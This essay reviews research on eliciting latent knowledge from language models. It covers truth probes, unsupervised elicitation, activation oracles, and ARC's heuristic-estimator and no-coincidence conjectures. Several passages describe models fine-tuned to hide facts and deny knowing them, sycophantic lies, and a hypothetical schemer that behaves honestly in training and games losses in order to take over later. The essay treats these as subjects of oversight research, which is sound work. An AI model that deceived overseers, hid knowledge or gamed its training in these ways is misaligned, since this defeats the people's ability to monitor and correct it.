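In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues separated a model's latent knowledge from its output. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on twelve datasets. Each fine-tuned model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic errors when it mentions Bob. For example, when an addition problem mentions Bob, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

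The main test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

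Training on Alice's questions doesn't determine whether a probe learns the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The experiment is good evidence that a reporter can stay truthful when the model's output is false. It is weaker evidence about human simulation, because Bob's errors come from a simple rule that fine-tuning attached to his name, not from an observer being fooled.

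The result also depended on the method. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap recovered fell from 87% to 83% for the best method that used labels, and from 67% to −1% for contrast-consistent search.

### When something is more salient than truth

Methods without labels have improved since then. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset itself. They search for labels with a high score on

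α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance and a contradiction might be two different answers to one math problem that are both marked correct. Fine-tuning Llama 3 models on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct ones for grade-school math and for common misconceptions.

In one of the paper's tasks, the model knows more than the human judges. It sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the man's. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the new method reached 80%, the same as training on the genders that the bloggers had reported. A reporter that simulated the annotators would have scored about 60%. However, the method used no human labels, so nothing in its training rewarded simulating anyone. The paper also compares the method with training on human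 labels, but the annotators' 48 training labels were only 53.8% correct. Neither result tests ARC's question, which is about a reporter that learns from *correct* human labels.

Wen and colleagues also found that the method was no more accurate than guessing when the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no basis for connecting the sun with quality.

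The opposite problem arises when a dataset has a feature that is more salient to the model than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 models. One method trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then used it to judge much harder statements.

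Each math problem came with a right and a wrong solution. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the prompt asked whether a public statement about politics was true, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

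The easy-to-hard probe's one clear success was detecting malicious computer commands. With the 70-billion-parameter model it reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method got above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67. A developer who had tested only the smaller model could not have known that the larger one would generalize better.

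The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments that have no correct answer, and every method's predictions were roughly as confident for the value judgments as for the math. Combining several probes, or combining labeled and unlabeled training, helped only in some cases.

### Truth probes in unfamiliar settings

A probe trained on correct labels can still fail on a new kind of statement. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes on three models with up to about 8 billion parameters generally did not transfer from one task to another, though some pairs of tasks worked better than others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from the fourth layer on were nearly perfect on simple factual statements. When applied to negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4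 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

Results on a larger model are more encouraging, except on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B that learned from one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but missed these lies. Training on every type together, including sycophancy, fixed this, so the model has some signal that covers them all. The exception still matters for ELK because a developer has to know to include sycophancy in the training data. Probes also transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in base models than in chat models, so the training that turns a model into an assistant seems to change how it represents these lies.

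Role-play is another test of whether a probe follows the model's knowledge or somebody else's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight existing probes on models that play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when comparing right and wrong answers from the same character. The paper also introduces datasets in which truth and some other property point in opposite directions. Many probes followed the other property, such as whether the response obeyed the instructions or how likely the model was to produce it. A simple new probe did best on both tests, so some of the failures came from poor training data.

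When a probe fails, the model may still represent the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work suggesting that a change of context rotates and rescales the direction that represents truth without destroying it. A probe fitted in one context would then measure the wrong direction in another.

### Getting the model to report on itself

A model can serve as its own reporter, without a separate probe. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In all three of their settings, the most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue, without reading its activations. This is useful for auditing, but the researchers had fine-tuned the models both to hold the secret and to deny knowing it.

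Other researchers train models to admit false answers. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether this training depends on the truth or on what the model believes, using difficult questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, with the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. When the admissions in training matched the truth but contradicted the model's belief, the model mostly stopped being honest in other situations. Much of that honesty returned when the admissions matched its belief instead of the truth.

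This supports ARC's choice of easy episodes that the predictor also gets right. It also suggests that careful labeling wouldn't be enough, because even perfectly accurate labels can train the wrong behavior when people have information that the model lacks.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a response to ELK. The method tells the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then describes a better evaluator when the model is used. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judges a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. Training used values of *s* from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with *s* = 0.

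After training with the descriptions, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without them and 47.6% after training with shuffled ones. But the results varied a lot, and three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic throughout. Correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1, so training had already rewarded honesty on the same kind of problem. In the SmartVault, training can't reward honest answers about tampering that nobody can detect.

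### Putting activations into words

The experimental system most like ARC's reporter is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples each. An oracle trained for one model can examine fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

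An oracle might give the right answer without learning anything from the model's reasoning, by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from its own knowledge. A human simulator does much the same with the predicted footage. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving a model the text instead of the activations. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on average either way, while Ministral 8B scored 0.68 with the text and 0.61 with the activations. In another test, where the two models knew different things, the model describing the activations often reported its own knowledge instead of the other model's.

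Later experiments rule out this explanation in some cases. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on three versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three read identical text, but the descriptions of their activations gave three different answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering the secret word for most of the models tested by describing the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

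Both papers use natural language autoencoders. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The reward doesn't depend on human judgments of what is true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used such an autoencoder to look for three things that Qwen3-8B knows but doesn't report: a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

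This is some of the best evidence that a reporter can extract knowledge that ordinary questions miss, but the reward depends only loosely on honesty. A description could earn a high reward by repeating the text word for word. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose early in training, but the scores on historical period then fell even as the descriptions became more useful for rebuilding activations. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only briefly at the end.

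When an oracle's description of a model's activations omits a fact, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that a concept can be present in the activations while a fine-tuned oracle fails to put it into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

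### What the results can settle

When a reporter stays truthful in one of these tests, a bet on generalization has succeeded for the models tested. This can be a good reason to use the reporter on similar models, but it doesn't refute the breaker, whose counterexample only requires a predictor that could exist.

The failures don't confirm ARC's account either. Most of these reporters followed punctuation, political leaning, obedience to instructions or a word at the end of the prompt, so they were neither translators nor human simulators. Developers should still worry about such errors.

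Human simulation that arose without training on errors would be much stronger evidence. Researchers would train a reporter only on correct answers to easy questions. On hard questions, the reporter would then give the conclusion that a fooled observer would reach, even though the prompt didn't state that conclusion and another method showed that the model knew the correct answer. This result would show that the predicted failure happens in real models, and it would make training on easy questions alone look like a bad bet.

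None of the experiments above found such a case. Sycophancy comes closest, since the Qwen model in the addition experiment already agreed with 47.4% of the user's wrong answers before Harris and colleagues trained it. But repeating an answer the user has stated is much easier than simulating an observer. The lack of a natural case is only mildly reassuring, because few of the experiments could have detected one.

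| Experiment | What an untruthful reporter could follow | How researchers knew the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues, vault | The measurements | They generated the programs |
| Mallen and colleagues | The model's answers for Bob | Arithmetic and existing datasets |
| Wen and colleagues, blogs | The annotators' guesses | Bloggers reported their gender |
| Canavan and colleagues, math | A character's opinion | Existing answers |
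| Harris and colleagues, addition | The user's answer | Arithmetic |
| Bazzani and Mossing | The model's answers from the text | Records about the writers and books |

In every row, someone other than the model could supply the answer, so none of these experiments covers tasks on which the model knows more than every available judge. Mallen and colleagues explain that experimenting where human experts struggle isn't practical, because there would be nothing to score the reporter against. Canavan and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, a method could fail unnoticed in use until the failure was catastrophic.

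A stronger model can sometimes act as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen3-8B at inferring the writers' attributes directly from the text, but developers have no stronger model to check their best one. Records can also replace a judge, as the bloggers' reports did. Bazzani and Mossing suggest building new tests for more capable models from attributes that help them predict text but that they can't reliably report. These would be harder tests of honest generalization, but they could cover only facts that somebody has recorded correctly.

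## The conjecture that every surprising behavior has an explanation

Each of the penalties in the ELK report favors the direct translator for some predictors and the human simulator for others. ARC now hopes to avoid choosing between the two by explaining how a whole network produces its behavior. People might not be able to read these explanations, but developers would use them to predict what the network will do on untried inputs and then train it against the prediction.

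In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes this as a move from a behavioral loss to a mechanistic one. A behavioral loss depends only on what a model does in training. Suppose model A is honest, and model B acts honestly in training but cheats when it can get away with it. If they give the same output on every training input, their behavioral losses are equal, and an adversarial model can deliberately keep them equal. Relying on a behavioral loss is therefore an empirical bet about how the model generalizes. A mechanistic loss would depend on how the model works inside. If two networks with the same architecture ever behave differently, their weights must differ, so a mechanistic loss could penalize B for what its weights would make it do outside training.

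Such a loss helps only if it distinguishes honest reporters from dishonest ones. The penalties on complexity and computation time also depended on more than a reporter's answers, but they measured only a proxy for honesty. A mechanistic loss is supposed to estimate the harmful behavior itself.

Christiano illustrates this with a chess model that sometimes doesn't try to win. An explanation of its behavior would never contain the words "the model is not trying". But an estimate of its chance of winning a particular game should be lower when it isn't trying, because the explanation has to include how trying leads to winning. Similarly, people could ask how likely they would be to find something that looks horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. Christiano calls the approach "far from bulletproof" because an AI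 might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

Another commenter asks why a model that games behavioral tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replies that ARC would still test the new loss against failure stories, including one in which a schemer wants a low loss so that it can take over later. He thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if training reliably produced models that game it, whereas current work on shaping generalization would fail in that case.

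All this requires explanations to exist. Christiano also bets that finding them is feasible, and he considers that the riskier of his two bets.

### Estimates that start from independence

A mathematical proof would be the strongest kind of explanation, but nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. Mathematicians also make confident estimates of things they can't prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether this reasoning could have formal rules, as proof does.

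Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*. It is extremely hard to calculate how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime. But someone who knows of no connection between the two events can multiply their probabilities:

1/ln *N* × 1/ln *N* = 1/ln² *N*.

This gives about *N*/ln² *N* pairs up to *N*. This estimate grows without limit as *N* increases, so there should be infinitely many twin primes. The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a relation.

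If *x* is a prime above 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Other divisors lower the estimate, but all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

A correction can also overturn an estimate completely. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one. But one number in each such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. The calculation accounted for chance in how the primes fall, but not for a connection that nobody had noticed yet.

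To formalize this, Christiano and colleagues start from a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and remains agnostic if the proof is invalid. A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity *X* and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always outputs a best guess:

Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ).

A heuristic estimator doesn't look for arguments itself. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5.

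| Arguments supplied | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| Proof that the digit for √101 is 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| Also a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| Proofs for all twenty digits | 78 |

A proof about one digit leaves the guesses for the others unchanged, because nothing connects them.

Logic circuits are closer to neural networks, since both calculate in steps. In one small circuit from the 2022 paper, two gates seem to output 1 with probability 3/8 each, and the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. If the two gates were independent, the last gate would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree. An argument that accounted for the shared input would correct the estimate.

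Running the circuit on random inputs can also show how often an output occurs, but this is impractical for very rare outputs. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while an argument about the circuit's structure can sometimes do it exponentially faster. Such arguments are appealing for AI safety for the same reason, since the worst behavior may be too rare to show up in any test.

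In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its output. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and their own best attempt often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The 2024 paper adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Before it receives the proof about √101, its best guess of its later estimate should still be 90. One way to make this precise is to require that the errors average out over a collection of problems. But Christiano and colleagues showed that one natural version of this requirement is #P-hard even for products of normally distributed variables, so a fast algorithm is very unlikely. They found that approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

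Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof moved the estimate further from the truth. This happens by chance even when people choose arguments fairly. Someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some, so trusting an estimator requires trusting the process that supplies its arguments.

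### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

The Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, uses another example from number theory to show how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. The question is whether half of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. The Liouville function λ(*i*) is +1 when *i* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 when it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. Let *S* be the average of λ(*i*) over the numbers up to 2³⁰. If exactly half of them have an even number of prime factors, *S* is 0.

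Suppose someone calculates λ for *m* of these numbers and adds up the results. There are two ways to turn the total into an estimate of *S*:

- sampling: total / *m*
- mechanistic: total / 2³⁰

Sampling relies on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate relies instead on the assumptions that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. The estimate therefore starts at 0, and each checked number moves it by only 1/2³⁰.

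If the values behave like coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate. With *m* = 10,000, sampling would typically be off by about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and the mechanistic estimate by about 1/√2³⁰ ≈ 0.00003. But if 55% of the numbers had an even number of factors, *S* would be 0.1. Sampling would reveal this, while the mechanistic estimate would stay close to 0 until someone explained the bias. The overview acknowledges that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". ARC claims that if one of the estimator's presumptions is false, there is an argument that would correct the estimate.

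Mathematicians proved long ago that the average of λ tends to 0 as the range grows. According to a footnote in the overview, the presumption that the values are uncorrelated was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with the primes. The hypothesis has since been proved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checkers had accepted it.

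The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the size of the Liouville sum. For every ε > 0, there is a constant *C* such that for all *x* ≥ 1,

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(*x*)| ≤ *C* × *x*^(1/2 + ε).

The sum of *x* independent coin flips, scored +1 and −1, is typically about *x*^(1/2) in size. The theorem therefore implies that the Liouville sum never grows much faster than a sum of coin flips, and that the average shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*x*. It doesn't give a figure for 2³⁰, because *C* depends on ε and could be large, but a computer can settle that case by counting.

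The theorem doesn't show that the values are independent, so the footnote goes too far. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … has a very small sum, although each term determines the next. Some Liouville values also determine others. Multiplying a number by 4 adds two prime factors, so λ(4*i*) always equals λ(*i*). Chowla's conjecture, a separate problem, includes the claim that neighboring values such as λ(*i*) and λ(*i* + 1) are uncorrelated on average. Mathematicians don't know how to derive this from the Riemann hypothesis.

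The estimate of *S* only needs the unchecked values to nearly cancel, and the theorem shows that they do when the range is large enough. Someone who treated the values as coin flips would have predicted this without a proof. The presumption of independence thus gave the right answer about the size of the sum, even though the values aren't independent.

### The no-coincidence principle

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, by the Alignment Research Center, quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why mathematicians often believe statements they can't prove. Most believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, it would be an outrageous coincidence, and there is no sign of anything that could cause it. Gowers bases the belief about π on the general principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous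 coincidence, there is a reason for it.

For estimators, the conjecture means that whenever a default estimate is badly wrong, some argument of reasonable length would correct it. Fermat's last theorem is a good test because the default estimate fails for one exponent. The theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues assume that whether a number is a sum of two *n*th powers is independent of whether it is an *n*th power, so the expected number of solutions is roughly the sum of 1/*a*ⁿ⁻² over all *a*.

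For *n* = 4 the sum is finite, and the first estimate gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers the estimate to 2.3%, and noticing that a solution can be scaled up to produce others lowers it to 1.4%. Two further corrections raise it to 2.2%. Checking more small cases then quickly brings it close to zero.

For *n* = 3 the sum grows without limit, though very slowly, so the estimated probability of a solution is 1. The estimate predicts about three solutions with *a* and *b* up to a million, but there are none. Chance alone would produce this result about 5% of the time. The actual reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Much more careful work shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, which lowers the estimated probability from 1 to 0.

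The estimate for a similar equation turned out to be right. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has no solutions. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Mathematicians found the first in 1988, and in the smallest, *d* is 422,481.

A neural network's good performance is also surprising, since a network with random weights would perform far worse. ARC infers that some structure in the weights must explain the good performance. Christiano hypothesizes that neural networks differ from the things mathematicians have explained only in being much more complex.

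In one sense, a short explanation is easy to find. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. More generally, if only one network in 2ᵏ has some property, we can list the networks that have it and identify ours by its position in the list, which takes about *k* fewer bits than describing it directly.

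But these descriptions are useless in practice, because rerunning the training takes as long as training did, and working through the list could take longer than the age of the universe. The principle is a substantial claim only if it requires an explanation that a computer can use quickly. According to its overview, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently guesses that an explanation might consist of a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. The overview describes many of ARC's thoughts on this as half-baked, because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It adds that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

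### A formal version for circuits

The claim that every surprising behavior has an explanation is hard to argue about without defining what counts as an explanation. The computational no-coincidence conjecture makes the claim precise for reversible circuits with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. A circuit *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

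This is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of them would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros. The probability that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, each of about a million inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The probability that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

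Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns *n* zeros at the end of an input into *n* ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a program can check. More exactly, there is a single fast program *V* such that:

1. for *every* circuit *C* with property *P*, there is *some* advice string π, not much longer than the circuit, for which *V* accepts *C* and π;
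2. for 99% of random circuits, *V* rejects *every* advice string.

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and the length of the advice is limited in the same way. The same *V* has to work for all circuits, but the advice can be different for each one. The first condition has no exceptions, so a single family of circuits that had the property for no checkable reason would refute the conjecture. The second condition prevents *V* from accepting everything.

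*V* may accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n*. Only 2ⁿ different endings now matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so the probability that the circuit has the property rises to about 1/e, or 37%. *V* must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and if it can't distinguish them from the rest, it may have to accept the rest too. Acceptance therefore means only that a circuit's structure makes the property plausible.

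This tolerance for mistakes separates the conjecture from a much stronger claim. If 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. It would imply that whenever no input to a circuit produces a certain output, there is a short proof of this that a fast program can check. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

ARC's earlier attempts to state the conjecture failed because they were too easy or badly posed. In the first, the surprising property was that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. But a program could test this fairly well by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation, and some natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output. ARC also considered counting triangles in random graphs, but a version of the principle there was true for an uninteresting reason. ARC would revise the present wording if someone found a clever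 way to satisfy it by sampling.

Nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona proves that a slightly weaker version, together with an additional assumption, implies much stronger versions. This strengthening has a limit because there are only finitely many circuits of a given size, so a low enough error rate would mean no errors at all. The conjecture would then amount to NP = coNP.

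Neyman, one of the ARC researchers who worked on the 2022 paper, reports that in some experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits that had the property also had very obvious structure that explained it. This is mildly encouraging, but small circuits are unlikely to have the property for obscure reasons anyway.

### The case for the principle and the doubts about it

Support for the principle comes mostly from the history of mathematics and physics. Christiano gives the example of a search algorithm that someone expects to work 1% of the time but works 99% of the time. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their analysis to roughly match the results. When physicists meet an unexplained phenomenon, they "throw grad students at it until it makes sense".

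A record like this partly reflects selection, because mathematicians choose problems they hope to understand and remember the ones they solved. A survey of unsolved problems is less vulnerable to this. Christiano and colleagues sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages about unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged the arguments themselves and had no formal test for bad ones. People also tend to pose conjectures they already have some reason to believe.

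David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts the principle but accepts that it could be true. The case that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. According to Matolcsi, this more or less commits ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

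He also has doubts about some theorems that ARC did explain. One is Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a number as a sum of four squares. He isn't convinced that its simplest explanation is as simple as the theorem, and he points out that nobody can settle this without a formal language for explanations and a definition of simplicity.

The informal principle has a serious weakness, because a defender can always reply that a missing explanation hasn't been found yet or that a long one is of reasonable length. The circuit conjecture is better in this respect because it limits the length of the advice and the running time of the checker.

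Another critic, a mathematician who did a work trial of about three months at ARC, at first rejected the idea of combining proofs with statistical estimates. Simple distributions turn up often in number theory, but he saw no more reason to build a theory on this than on the fact that π is often the right answer in a trigonometry exam. He changed his mind after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A circuit might always output 0 because a theorem guarantees it, or because the arrangement of its gates makes any other output very unlikely. A complete account of why circuits behave surprisingly would have to include both kinds of reason.

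He still thinks a sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will almost certainly fail, or be impossible to prove, because of two well-known obstacles. First, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a circuit could behave as it does because one of these statements is true. Second, modern cryptography lets people build programs that behave as they do for a reason nobody can find without a secret key.

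The formal conjecture may survive both objections. It only requires that suitable advice exists, and the advice could include the secret key. *V* doesn't need a proof either. If a circuit searches for a contradiction in some set of axioms, *V* could accept it just because the advice shows that it does this, since random circuits almost never do anything like this. Cryptography is a much greater threat to the hope of *finding* explanations. ARC's response is to watch a network's structure develop during training instead of analyzing only the finished weights.

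The conjecture avoids these objections because it is very weak, but ARC needs a stronger result. *V* only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a relevant way, whereas a mechanistic loss requires a number accurate enough to train against. One commenter urged ARC to show that the circuit conjecture implies the result it wants for neural networks, and sketched a separate conjecture about the performance of transformers, the type of network used in current language models. ARC describes its own conjecture as an attempt to state its beliefs more concretely, and admits that the conjecture could be true for an unsatisfying reason.

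*refuting NCP*, a personal research note, suggests that the principle should hold for many "squishy systems", roughly those that can be compressed, but not in general. If this is right, the principle might be false as a general mathematical claim and still be true of every network that people train. ARC would then be making an empirical bet about what training produces.

ARC's position has become bolder since Matolcsi's criticism in early 2025. At the time, ARC expected to treat some logical facts inside a network as inexplicable. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC no longer believes this and now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. The only exceptions are facts about the outside world that a model has to learn from data, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". This makes the claim easier to test, because if ARC fails to explain a behavior, it can't dismiss that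 behavior as a brute fact.

The principle is best classed as a mathematical conjecture supported by induction from cases, and it may never be proved. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit has the property by chance. The center thinks people might still find a particular *V* that appears to work, and their confidence in it would then rest on how well it had worked so far.

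Christiano calls the principle "a philosophically bold bet" and thinks it is very likely true. His confidence seems reasonable for the claim that surprising facts have some kind of reason. It is less clear that the reasons are always compact enough to use. The supporting cases are ones human mathematicians could handle, and a network with trillions of parameters is far beyond anything they have explained.

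If some behavior of a network had no such explanation, a mechanistic estimate could miss it. Developers might notice this on the training data, where they can compare the estimate with the measured loss, but they would have no measurement for situations that haven't arisen yet.

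## Whether explanations can be found at an affordable cost

Even if the no-coincidence principle is true and every surprising behavior of a neural network has an explanation, developers still have to find the explanation. Some things are easy to check but hard to find. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but recovering the primes from their product is far harder. The reasons for a network's behavior could be just as hard to recover.

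ARC also needs the search for explanations to take little computation. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, writes that ARC limits the search to a percentage of the computation used to train the model, and hopes that developers will be able to afford this. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

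### Searching alongside training

Christiano set out the case that explanations can be found efficiently in ARC's 2022 *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* ARC had to define explanations formally, find them for important behaviors, and check whether a given explanation accounts for a particular instance of a behavior. He considered finding explanations the main technical risk because he had no simple argument for why it should be feasible.

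The explanations have to be specific enough to distinguish ordinary causes from tampering. Suppose a model often predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. Christiano offers a caricature in which a single neuron represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Finding this neuron would be the hard part of explaining the predictions. Anyone who found it could also notice when the model predicted a face while the neuron was off.

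His argument that the search might be affordable goes as follows:

1. Given a formal test of explanations, a computer can score any candidate, so finding a good one becomes a well-defined search problem.
2. An explanation might need no more parameters than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion, so 175 billion should be enough to explain why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together.
3. If developers found models by trying parameters at random, finding an explanation of this size would take no longer than finding the model.
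4. If they instead improved a model through small random changes, they could update the explanation after each change. This is affordable if the update to the explanation is never larger than the change to the model.
5. Gradient descent is harder to analyze, but Christiano thinks that an argument for small random changes could very plausibly be extended to it.

A well-defined search problem can still be intractable, as factoring shows, so most of the weight falls on the claim about size.

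### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano himself gives a counterexample to that claim. The Game of Life's rules for which cells live and die take perhaps 200 bits to write down, so a model that simulates the game can be tiny. Suppose two sensors watch cells that are far apart, and the second often detects a live cell a fixed time after the first. The reason is gliders, patterns of five live cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. A glider that passes the first sensor will reach the second unless something gets in its way.

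Other correlations might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Listing which of these cells are alive takes 250 bits, which is more than the rules take, and such patterns can be arbitrarily large. A search only as long as the search for the rules could therefore miss the explanation.

Christiano's repair is to search as hard as the model computes. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only because they often form by chance. Suppose each cell starts alive with a probability of 10%. A given block of three by three cells then contains a glider of a given shape with probability

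0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1/150,000.

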